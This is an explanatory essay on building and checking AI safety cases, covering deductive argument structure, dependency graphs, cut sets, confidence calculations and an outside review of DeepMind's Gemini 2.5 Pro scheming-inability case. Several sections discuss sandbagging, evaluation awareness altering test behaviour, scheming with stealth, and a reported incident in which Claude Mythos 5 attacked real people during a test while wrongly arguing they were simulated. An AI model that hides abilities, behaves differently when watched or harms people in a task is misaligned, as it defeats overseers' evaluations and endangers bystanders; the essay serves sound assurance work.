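Reasoning steps should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be. This usually means adding a premise, called a side claim. For example, three claims may suggest that a software testing process is sound: the method for judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the engineers tested the actual software. They do not guarantee it, since something else might have gone wrong. Adding the side claim that nothing else threatens the soundness of the process makes the step deductive. The side claim then needs its own evidence,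 much as a list of hazards does.

The same rule exposes a gap in the argument for M. The skill branch rests on the low test scores and on the assumption that testers drew out M's full abilities. Both could be true and M could still help attackers if the tests left out a skill that novices need, such as adapting existing malware. The branch needs a further premise, B: a model that scores below the threshold on these tasks, with its abilities fully drawn out, cannot noticeably help a novice. The indented list for M in the first section omitted B, so the deletion test could not reveal that the branch depended on it.

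People writing a safety case often know that a step is incomplete before they know what it lacks. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software could add an unsupported side claim, "something missing here", to every such step. This turns the missing premise into a declared assumption with no support, which a program can find, but only if somebody has already noticed the gap.

For evidential steps, the author must explain why the evidence supports the claim, and the evidence must help to tell the claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how likely it would be if c were false:

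(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without hacking skill would score below the threshold 95% of the time. If a skilled model tested by experts would score that low only 5% of the time, the measure is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. If a skilled model tested carelessly would score that low 85% of the time, the measure is (0.95 − 0.85) / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 0.06. The test report could be identical in both cases. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against calculating such numbers, since they think rough judgements of low, medium and high bring much of the benefit.

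They apply the idea to the method for judging test results. The evidence that this method is sound is that it worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, the evidence doesn't apply to the changed parts, and without further information it has zero weight.

Working out such conditions from scratch for every case would be slow, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend developing general theories, such as a theory of what makes testing sound, that experts can review once and authors can reuse. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes these theories as templates that an author fills in to produce part of a case.

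### Proof links and safety-case links

A link in a safety case and a link in a checked proof can look the same on the page, but they differ in almost every other respect:

| | Link taken from a Lean proof | Link in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Who draws it | Software, from the code | The author |
| What it asserts | This proof uses that result | These premises together are reason enough to believe the claim |
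| What checks it | Lean's kernel | Human reviewers |
| What happens if a needed premise is missing | Lean rejects the proof | The diagram can still look complete |
| Whether new evidence can break it | No, unless it reveals a bug in Lean | Yes |

Software can check, for example, whether a safety-case diagram contains loops, whether its arrows join permitted kinds of node and whether every branch ends somewhere. These checks do not show whether the premises support the claim. SCSC likewise notes that GSN documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true.

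The last row of the table matters most after release, because new developments can undermine a claim in a safety case, but not a theorem such as the one that there are infinitely many primes. If a hobbyist builds a tool that doubles M's score on the hacking tasks, the developer's test report is still an accurate record of what the testers saw, but it no longer supports the claim that M lacks the skill.

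Evidence also supports claims by degrees. Rushby explains that each item gives a claim some support and that several together give it more. Removing one of three test reports weakens the support for a claim, but may or may not leave enough. The deletion test gives a clear answer for reasoning steps, where each premise is either necessary or not. At the bottom of the graph, where evidence supports claims, someone has to judge whether the remaining evidence is enough.

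### Moving the doubt into a premise

How much would it help to make every reasoning step deductive? Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, considers a piece of reasoning that he says most safety arguments contain in some form:

1. Hazard identification was adequate.
2. All identified hazards are acceptably managed.
3. Therefore, all hazards are acceptably managed.

This inference is not deductive. A competent team can use a good method and still overlook a hazard, and an accident involving that hazard would show the conclusion to be false. Premise 2 is that the team has dealt with every hazard it listed, while the conclusion is that it has dealt with every hazard. The conclusion would follow if the list were also complete, but the word "adequate" does not guarantee that.

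Changing premise 1 to "All hazards have been identified", which states that H lies within L, makes the argument valid. But the evidence for the new premise is still that a competent team used a good method, and inferring from this that the team identified all hazards is as uncertain as before. Graydon concludes that the change "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

Rushby accepts that the doubt remains but thinks its location matters. If a step is only likely to hold, it must lack some premise that would make it valid. An author who knows that premise should state it, because nobody can estimate how much doubt an unknown premise carries. Reviewers can check a deductive step separately from the rest of the case by asking whether its conclusion could be false while all its premises are true. The remaining doubt is then in the lowest-level premises, which people assess by weighing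 evidence.

Rushby also expects deductive steps to have a psychological benefit. An author who calls a step merely likely admits that it may depend on other conditions, whereas one who offers a deductive step tells reviewers that the stated conditions are the only ones that matter, "and this is where we make our stand". Rushby concedes that the deductive claim is philosophically "hubris", since there may always be unknown conditions, but he thinks such a definite assertion provokes effective review.

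One objection is that deductive steps may be too hard to construct. Rushby replies that the difficulty may be real, in which case an easier argument would only conceal it. If nobody can make a satisfactory argument for a system, he would change the system's design.

A more serious difficulty is that anyone can make any step valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". That premise gives a reviewer almost nothing specific to check. "All hazards have been identified" is better, because a single counterexample refutes it. A reviewer who knows about email fraud could refute it for model M in a sentence. The benefit therefore comes from stating a premise specific enough for someone to refute. Rushby's argument includes no experiment testing whether reviewers respond as he expects.

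### Templates for AI systems

AI safety cases mostly use adapted versions of these forms. Goemans and colleagues wrote their cyberattack template in CAE. Their premise that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only key sources of underelicitation works as a side claim, though they don't call it one. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also uses CAE. It reviews 112 studies, whose numbers rose sharply from 2024, and sorts their claims, arguments and evidence into types that developers can combine.

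Many of their sample claims include conditions. In one, a system counts as safe when it handles text-only inputs from internal sources and authorised employees use it. Such limits are sensible because few AI systems are safe in every setting, but they resemble the theorem that begins "if L2 holds". A program that lists unsupported nodes will not find the condition, because it is part of a claim's wording. The developer needs a further claim, with evidence, that the system will receive only such inputs and have only such users.

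The sample arguments vary in how much they leave unstated. One concludes that a system poses no unacceptable risks because it follows the developer's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses such risks. The conclusion follows from the two premises. Only the second is doubtful, and it is so sweeping that a reviewer is unlikely to miss it.

Lee and colleagues illustrate deductive reasoning with another example, an AI system for evaluating documents that has policies, tests, access controls and monitoring. The system passes the criteria for each, including at least 95% success on tests of fairness and robustness, so they conclude that it is "acceptable and safe". The conclusion follows only with the added premise that any system meeting all four sets of criteria is safe. The system could meet them all and still mishandle a kind of document that the tests left out.

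A third example has a wider gap between its stated premise and its conclusion. The conclusion is that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. The stated premise is that training makes it refuse forbidden requests "across tested scenarios". The argument also needs the premises that the system would refuse untested forbidden requests and that nobody can remove the training.

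These are short illustrations, and a full safety case would contain more. But developers will copy from a template, so a premise missing from the template could be missing from every case built on it.

AI systems also make it harder to link evidence to claims. Lee and colleagues point out that a company may build a product on another firm's model, which that firm can change without notice. After a change, the company's test results describe an earlier model, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of evidence from an earlier version of the software. A safety-case graph would need to record which version each test used, and someone would have to recheck the links after every update.

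### What a formal check would catch

Some researchers have proposed translating safety arguments into symbols so that software can check them. Graydon searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalize safety, security and similar arguments, and found 20 papers. Six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion. None of the 20 gave substantial evidence of any benefit, or that the problem they addressed was common. Graydon selected and read the papers alone, and checked only the first 60 results when a search returned a long list, so he may have missed some. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

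One proposal in the survey, by Haley and colleagues, combines both kinds of reasoning. They write an "outer" argument in formal logic to prove that a system meets a security requirement. One premise might be that anyone with the personnel department's credentials works in that department. They support that premise with an "inner" argument in Toulmin's style, for example that honest administrators hand out the credentials in person. Haley and colleagues report that constructing the proof reveals which premises security depends on. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the proof and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments. Graydon notes that Haley and colleagues never explain why the outer argument has to be formal.

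A formal check can find mistakes in an argument's form, which would remain even if meaningless symbols replaced all the words. It can detect circular arguments, premises that contradict each other and conclusions that do not follow. For example, a developer might argue, "A model that lacks hacking skill fails our tests. Model M failed our tests. Therefore M lacks hacking skill." This has the same form as "Dogs have four legs, my cat has four legs, therefore my cat is a dog". A proof checker would reject it, and the developer would have to defend the stronger premise that any model that fails the tests lacks the skill. That premise is false if a model can fail on purpose.

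A checker cannot find mistakes that depend on what the words mean. Graydon gives an example in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Its premises are that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, so the program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. An AI safety case could contain a similar mistake with a word like "unable", if it meant "scored below the threshold" in the evidence and "could not do it with any tools" in the top claim.

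A checker also cannot test whether a rule is sound when the author simply asserts it. An author could write that code which has passed review and unit tests will meet its deadlines, and the checker would apply that rule even though neither review nor unit tests measure speed. Nor can it determine whether a list of hazards is complete, because that depends on the world outside the argument. Graydon adds that people cannot safely leave the logic to the software and review the premises in isolation. A timing measurement made on the assumption that nothing interrupts a task may look fine until a reviewer sees which claim relies on it.

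How often do real safety cases contain mistakes of each kind? Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, offer some evidence from 2006. Two of them independently read three published safety cases and then agreed on which passages contained faulty reasoning. The first case concerned a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second was for a Swiss store for radioactive waste in a layer of rock called Opalinus Clay, and the third was for European airspace as a whole. They found 45 flaws:

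| Flaw | Aircraft separation | Waste store | Whole airspace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons that do not bear on the claim | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Key evidence left out | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Distracting material | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong conclusion drawn | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Treating the whole as if it were just its parts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
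| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 | 45 |

The aircraft separation case had four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence of a valid design for pilot training. Three stated only that someone had specified various parts of the training, which does not show that the design is good. In the whole-airspace case, one argument covered each region separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

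The total overstates the variety of mistakes, because 15 of the 16 instances of irrelevant reasons came from one inference used repeatedly. Counting it once leaves 31 distinct flaws. Only about five of these were caught by both reviewers, so a single reader would have missed many. The sample is also small, the two airspace cases were preliminary, and Greenwell and colleagues chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

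The reviewers found 43 of the 45 flaws in the two airspace cases, which they read as GSN diagrams totalling 11 pages. The other two flaws were in the waste-store case, which was 22 pages of bulleted text. Three cases are too few to show that diagrams cause mistakes, and the waste-store authors may have argued better. But the airspace cases contained flaws even though their authors had already set out the premises and links. Graydon judged that none of the seven kinds of flaw was strictly formal. A proof checker could stop an author from drawing the wrong conclusion from premises already in symbols, but the author could still assert a bad premise or rule, and only a person who understood the subject would notice.

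## How can a graph show which assumptions carry the most weight?

Once an author has recorded the links in an argument, software can work out which claims would lose support if a premise about the world were false, though it cannot tell whether the premise is true. The simplest calculation follows the links upwards from an assumption and lists every claim that depends on it. In the argument for releasing model M, assumption A is that testers got as much out of M as real users will. The links from A lead up to the skill branch S, the safeguard branch R and the top claim T, while the links from the skill tests, E1, lead up only to S and T.

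A reviewer can use such a list to see what to recheck when something changes, but not which claims would lose their support. T is on both lists, yet it would keep its support without E1 and lose it without A. Assurance 2.0 applies a strict version of this trace to open doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim above it. That rule suits an argument in which every premise is necessary. For M, it would leave T unsupported because of a doubt about the skill tests, even if nobody doubted the safeguards.

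### Joint premises and alternatives

To predict which claims would lose support if an assumption were removed, a program has to know how premises combine, and ordinary arrows do not record that. Arrows from S and R to T could mean that T needs both or that either is enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, solved the same problem for Lean proofs with hyperedges, which are arrows that can start from several nodes at once. The conclusion of a hyperedge needs all of those nodes. Two hyperedges that end at the same node are alternative ways to support it.

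The argument for M needs four hyperedges, written here from premises to conclusion. B is the premise that a model cannot noticeably help a novice if its scores are low and its abilities have been fully drawn out.

- {E1, A, B} → S
- {E2, A} → R
- {S} → T
- {R} → T

If T needed both branches, a single hyperedge, {S, R} → T, would replace the last two. A program can now run the deletion test with one rule: a claim has support if at least one hyperedge leads to it from nodes that all have support. The program deletes an assumption, applies the rule until nothing changes, and checks whether T still has support.

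Chen and colleagues use their graph to decide what to ask a mathematician. Their tool, MathEye, inserts the placeholder `sorry` wherever a step fails in a proof drafted by a language model. It then searches for the set of unproved statements that would complete the proof and take the least effort to check. In one example, a draft lacks proofs of two facts about a function, with estimated checking efforts of 1 and 2. Both facts are used to prove a single lemma with a checking effort of 2, so MathEye presents only the lemma to the mathematician. With a mathematician's help, it completed 28 of 30 test theorems, and choosing questions this way cut their number by 55% compared with asking about every gap.

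M's developer could use the same calculation to decide where to start. If every item takes the same effort to support, supporting A and E2 is the least work that is enough for T. Work on a safety case should continue beyond that set, because a second line of defence protects the developer if the first fails. A mathematician, by contrast, gains no certainty from a second proof of a theorem.

### From sufficient sets to cut sets

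Johan de Kleer had worked out how to track sufficient sets four decades earlier. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is software that records why a reasoning program treats each statement as true. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a version that labels every statement with the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows. The label of T would contain two sets, {A, B, E1} and {A, E2}.

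To compute a label, the system takes one set from the label of each premise and merges them, and does this for every combination. It then discards any merged set that contains another, because the smaller one is enough, and any that contains assumptions known to contradict each other. In de Kleer's example, with different letters, a program infers that y = 0 from two premises:

| Statement | Sets of assumptions that suffice |
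|---|---|
| x + y = 1 | {p, q} or {q, r, s} |
| x = 1 | {p, r} or {s, t} |
| y = 0, all combinations | {p, q, r}, {p, q, s, t}, {p, q, r, s}, {q, r, s, t} |
| y = 0, final label | {p, q, r} or {q, r, s, t} |

The system drops {p, q, r, s} because it contains the smaller set {p, q, r}. It drops {p, q, s, t} because p, q and t together lead to a contradiction. Both remaining sets include r, so y = 0 can't be derived without r, although each of its premises can. A safety case could contain the same kind of contradiction if one claim depended on the company keeping no records of users' conversations and another depended on staff checking those records for misuse. Each claim might look well supported, but the case could not rely on both.

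Reliability engineers usually ask the opposite question, which is what would have to fail for the whole system to fail. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of assumptions whose loss leaves the top claim without support. It can be worked out from the label, since it must include at least one member of every sufficient set. T has three:

| Minimal cut set | How T loses its support |
|---|---|
| A | Neither set of tests shows what real users could get from M |
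| E1 and E2 | Both sets of test results turn out to be unusable |
| B and E2 | Low scores do not rule out helping novices, and the refusal results are unusable |

An assumption that forms a cut set by itself is load-bearing. Cut sets would also help an investigator after an accident. If someone used M in an attack that T had ruled out, and every step of the argument was deductive, then each sufficient set must contain something false. Either A was false, or both branches had failed for separate reasons. De Kleer's system can use similar reasoning to help find faults in electronic circuits. It assumes that each component works, predicts measurements from those assumptions, and narrows down which parts could be faulty when a measurement contradicts a prediction.

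These lists can become very long. If a top claim needs 20 lower claims, each with two alternative supports, it has 20 minimal cut sets but more than a million sufficient sets. If it instead has 20 alternative routes of two premises each, these numbers are reversed. *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* (Provan, 1988) analyses how hard the sets are to compute. De Kleer considered the method practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because a program rarely has to examine most of the combinations. A reviewer who wants only the load-bearing assumptions can find them more easily by running the deletion test once for each assumption.

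### The example with numbers

Suppose A has a 0.90 probability of being true. The skill branch also depends on E1 and B, which have a 0.95 probability of both being true, and the safeguard branch also depends on E2, which has a 0.95 probability of being true. These numbers are invented, and the two branches have nothing in common except A.

| | Calculation | Probability of support |
|---|---|---|
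| Either branch alone | 0.90 × 0.95 | 0.855 |
| T, treating the branches as independent | 1 − (1 − 0.855)² | 0.979 |
| T, counting A once | 0.90 × (1 − 0.05²) | 0.898 |

The chance that T loses its support is about 10%. The calculation that gives 0.979 puts it at about 2% because it allows A to be false for the skill tests and true for the safeguard tests, which is impossible for a single statement. A tree that draws A twice can lead to this mistake because it doesn't show a program that the two copies are the same statement. In a graph with one shared node, the program counts A once.

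How the branches connect to T matters as much as whether they share an assumption. If T needed both branches, the same numbers would give 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

The cut sets show where the 10% comes from. A fails with probability 0.10, whereas both branches' own premises fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Improving the tests' own premises therefore achieves very little:

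| Change | Probability that T has support |
|---|---|
| None | 0.898 |
| Raise both branches' own premises from 0.95 to 0.99 | 0.900 |
| Raise A from 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.948 |
| Add a third ground, with probability 0.80, that does not rest on A | 0.980 |

The third ground might be that only vetted security professionals can use M, so novices never get access. It is weaker than either existing branch, but adding it helps more than perfecting both of them because it still holds if A is false.

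If the author split A into two assumptions, one for each branch, the graph would have no shared node, and a program would again calculate 0.979 for T. But the two assumptions could still fail for the same reason, such as too little time for testing before release. Suppose there was enough time with probability 0.95, and that each branch holds with probability 0.90 if there was and fails if there wasn't. Each branch still has a probability of 0.855, but the probability of T is now 0.95 × (1 − 0.10²), or about 0.94. The program can calculate this only if someone notices the common cause and adds a node for it.

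### How sure must each part be?

Barrett and colleagues tried this kind of calculation on part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues. They chose the claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It rests on three narrower claims: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each has a side claim about its evidence, and another side claim covers the step that combines the three, for a total of seven parts.

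Barrett and colleagues combined the parts in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven probabilities of being wrong and subtracts the total from 1. With illustrative values between 0.6 and 0.9, the product method gave 0.17 and the sum-of-doubts method gave a number below zero, which counts as no confidence. They then calculated how sure the developer would have to be of each part to be 95% sure of the seven-day claim. If p is the confidence in each part, the product method requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 0.9927. The sum-of-doubts method requires 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is 0.9929. With either method, the developer would have to be about 99.3% sure of every part. They think that would be extremely difficult, and a full safety case has many more parts.

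The result depends on three conditions. The claim must depend on all seven parts, with no substitutes. The developer must be equally sure of each part, since if confidence in one were only 95%, the other six would have to be certain. The parts must also be independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubt because the same team and budget may serve all three functions. They list independence as a condition of both methods, but adding up the doubts gives a lower limit on confidence in the claim even without it, because the chance that at least one part fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

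When seven necessary parts tend to fail together because of shared causes, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their individual probabilities, but when two alternative branches tend to fail together, as with M, the chance that at least one holds is lower than if they were independent. A developer who ignores shared causes is therefore too pessimistic about a chain of necessary claims and too optimistic about its backups. Independent backups are still valuable, since two such routes with about 78% confidence each are enough for 95% confidence in the top claim.

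Barrett and colleagues also point out that every added claim that is not certain lowers the result, so a more thorough case can score worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the numbers by hand to make up for this, but these adjustments are subjective.

### Can the numbers be trusted?

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown such numbers mean much. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 proposals. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine proposals. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could replicate, and one had an example that did not suit the test.

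Six of the methods let strong evidence hide missing or contrary evidence. In one counterexample, an argument covers 21 hazards, and the method calculates a belief of 0.801 that the argument is sufficient. When the evidence for one hazard becomes strongly negative, that belief falls only to 0.765, and the method still rates the argument as acceptable. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the belief dropped to 0.079. For another method, they used an example system with two known hazards. When they cut confidence that the hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%.

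The product method avoids that last mistake, because multiplying by a number near zero gives a number near zero. Its result can still depend on how an author divides up the hazards. Twenty hazards with 99% confidence each give an overall confidence of 82%, but an assessor who treats them as one hazard might well assign 99%.

Every method also needs input probabilities, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them. Barrett and colleagues suggest using several language models as a panel of experts, which they say would make the estimates reproducible. But estimates can be reproducible without being accurate, as in Graydon and Holloway's example of a method that always reports medium confidence. Graydon and Holloway also warn that numbers can make an assessment look more precise than it is. They accept probability theory but see no justification for basing decisions about critical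 systems on these methods without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy. Barrett and colleagues' calculation uses hypothetical inputs, so it doesn't provide that evidence.

The graph supports some conclusions without any probabilities. A is a cut set by itself, so confidence that T has support can't exceed confidence that A is true. More safeguard tests of the same kind can't raise that limit. If users were also vetted, A would no longer be a cut set by itself, as long as the vetting doesn't depend on A.

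This approach no longer ranks cut sets by likelihood. If A were almost certain and both branches' own premises were doubtful, the larger cut sets would be the main worry. Someone then has to judge roughly how vulnerable, in Dewar's sense, each assumption is.

### Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in use?

Many AI safety cases assume that a model behaves in use as it did in tests (assumption D). In the argument for M, A depends on D. If M hides its skills when it suspects a test, the testers will not draw out everything that real users can. If it refuses more often when it suspects a test, the red team's results will look better than they should. Since T depends on A, D is load-bearing too. The same doubt applies to a published safety case from Google DeepMind.

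Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability, and that some reason about how to respond. This weakens the case for D but does not refute D, which fails only if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

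A developer could look for such a difference by monitoring the model after release, but monitoring may become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in those tests.

A model can be wrong about being in a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even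 when the model thinks the setting is simulated. D therefore matters mainly for reassuring results. If M helped an attacker during a test, its developer could not dismiss the result by saying that M knew it was a test.

There is less evidence about how behaviour changes when a model is aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. This is dangerous because tests could make a model look safer than it is, but the experiments used older models.

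For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with access to the model's internal workings review transcripts of automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored how much awareness of being tested had influenced the model's choices. In 43% of transcripts the score was at least 6 out of 10, the level at which the internal evidence connects awareness to a concrete choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A model that treats a situation as a test might behave better, behave worse or only word its answer differently, and the results would be falsely reassuring only if it behaved better.

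Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". That argument has eight main claims. A dependency graph could link the limitation to each claim that relies on test behaviour, so readers could see whether the claims offered as separate grounds all share it.

M's developer could support D directly by comparing M's behaviour with and without awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, says outside evaluators would need access to a model's internals to do this well, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The developer could also add a ground that does not need D, such as the vetting of users, which depends on who gets access to M and not on how M behaved in the tests.

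## What have outside reviewers found in published AI safety cases?

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. The case relies heavily on how the model behaved in tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind had drawn its claims and evidence as a diagram, so the review also offers some evidence about how much such diagrams help.

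### DeepMind's argument

The argument concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act against the developer's wishes without anyone noticing. Situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models and about one's own deployment, using those facts to reach a goal, and looking for more of them. In simplified form, with new labels, the argument runs:

- **T.** The model could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it was misaligned. *(Needs both items below.)*
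  - **N.** To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both abilities.
    - **N1.** It would need the stealth of a top human.
    - **N2.** It would need basic situational awareness.
  - **L.** The model lacks at least one of them. *(Holds if L1 or L2 holds.)*
    - **L1.** It lacks the stealth of a top human, since it did worse than people on stealth tests.
    - **L2.** It lacks basic situational awareness, since it failed tests of that.

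If N and L are true, T must be true. T also follows from N1 and L1 alone, or from N2 and L2 alone. T doesn't depend on any single one of these four claims, so a critic who wants to show that T has no support must undermine both pairs or an assumption they share.

### How the review worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. The team included Stephen Barrett, who led the 2025 study of confidence in safety cases, and Robin Bloomfield, co-creator of Assurance 2.0. Each member did background reading on safety cases and the method, then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts.

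In the structured stage that followed, the reviewers compared the top claim with published guidance on what such a claim should specify. Two of them then checked every element of the argument, each taking one branch before criticising the other's work. The team also searched for counter-examples, read the sources DeepMind cited and judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.

DeepMind clarified the intended top claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers still could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had meant it only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, and Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists deceptive alignment among the dangerous capabilities the company tests for. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, which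 may be stricter than those DeepMind was trying to meet.

### A top claim wider than its support

DeepMind's text repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm "via scheming", and its abstract says the model is "almost certainly incapable" of causing such harm. The top claim in the diagram omits both "via scheming" and "almost certainly". Read literally, it also covers harm that a model causes openly or by mistake. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, but the argument below the claim is about scheming.

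The claim also leaves "model X" and "deployment Y" as placeholders. The evidence concerns particular models in an "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind did not specify whether "model" included the tools, memory and other software around it, and a test of the model alone may reveal little about what the whole system can do.

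Several other terms lacked a precise meaning, including "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". The paper did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

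The reviewers also found missing warrants. DeepMind claimed that its stealth tests reflect the ability a model would need for real scheming, and attached the test materials directly to that claim without explaining why they supported it. Goemans and colleagues' cyberattack template has the same kind of gap.

### Evidence that was only a label

DeepMind supports N1 by comparing the model with employees. It claims that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and infers that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do so. In the diagram, the evidence for the claim about humans is labelled "threat modelling and examples".

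The reviewers looked for this evidence in the paper and found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies. The nearest thing was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They called this an intuitive analogy. It holds only if developers oversee AI agents at least as closely as they oversee people, and if AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

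A program that lists claims with nothing under them would miss this gap, because the diagram has something under this one. The label was still useful because it let a reader see exactly what should be in the paper, but someone had to check whether it was there.

The evidence for N2 is labelled "expert consensus". DeepMind cited two works for it, and the reviewers read both. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but does not establish how much. A 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues also describes failures that require no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The two sources therefore support a weaker claim than DeepMind made.

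### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues also looked for cases where people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

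In both cases, someone had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary controls didn't stop it, so nobody needed exceptional stealth. If such damage can happen by accident, a misaligned model with the same access might not need to be as stealthy as a top human.

The CrowdStrike case is the stronger of the two, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could dispute even the CrowdStrike case, since an outage that costs billions may not "significantly harm humanity". Without a definition of that phrase, the premise is hard to support or refute.

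DeepMind could also reply that its premise was about sabotage, whereas these were accidents, in which the engineers had no intention to hide. The premise in the diagram doesn't distinguish between the two, so the counter-examples apply to it as written. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim in the text, that oversight stops deliberate sabotage. The reviewers also mention Société Générale, though they give no details. That French bank lost billions of euros in 2008 through a trader who had concealed his positions, so the case is closer to what DeepMind had in mind.

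If N1 fails, the route through stealth fails too. The route through situational awareness is unaffected because it uses only N2 and L2, so the counter-examples cannot defeat T by themselves.

### Twenty listed doubts

The element-by-element check produced a list of 20 defeaters. The reviewers marked 10 of them as doubts that DeepMind had already noted. Grouped by the part of the argument they challenge, they are:

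| Part of the argument | Defeaters listed | Already noted by DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the top claim (T) | 1 | 0 |
| Harm needs both abilities (N) | 3 | 0 |
| Harm needs top human-level stealth (N1) | 6 | 5 |
| Harm needs basic situational awareness (N2) | 2 | 0 |
| Stealth tests (L1) | 4 | 3 |
| Situational-awareness tests (L2) | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 10 |

DeepMind's own doubts all concern the comparison with employees or the test results. It noted, for example, that AI agents may act too fast for human overseers, and that its human test scores were few and noisy. The reviewers added the most doubts higher in the argument, where DeepMind had listed none about the scope of T or about whether harm requires both abilities.

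The division between old and new doubts is approximate. The reviewers count the arbitrariness of the pass mark for the situational-awareness tests as a new doubt, yet elsewhere they quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

DeepMind called its own doubts important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers found no estimate of the risk these doubts left and no explanation of why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0's strict rule on unresolved defeaters, T was already unsupported before the reviewers began.

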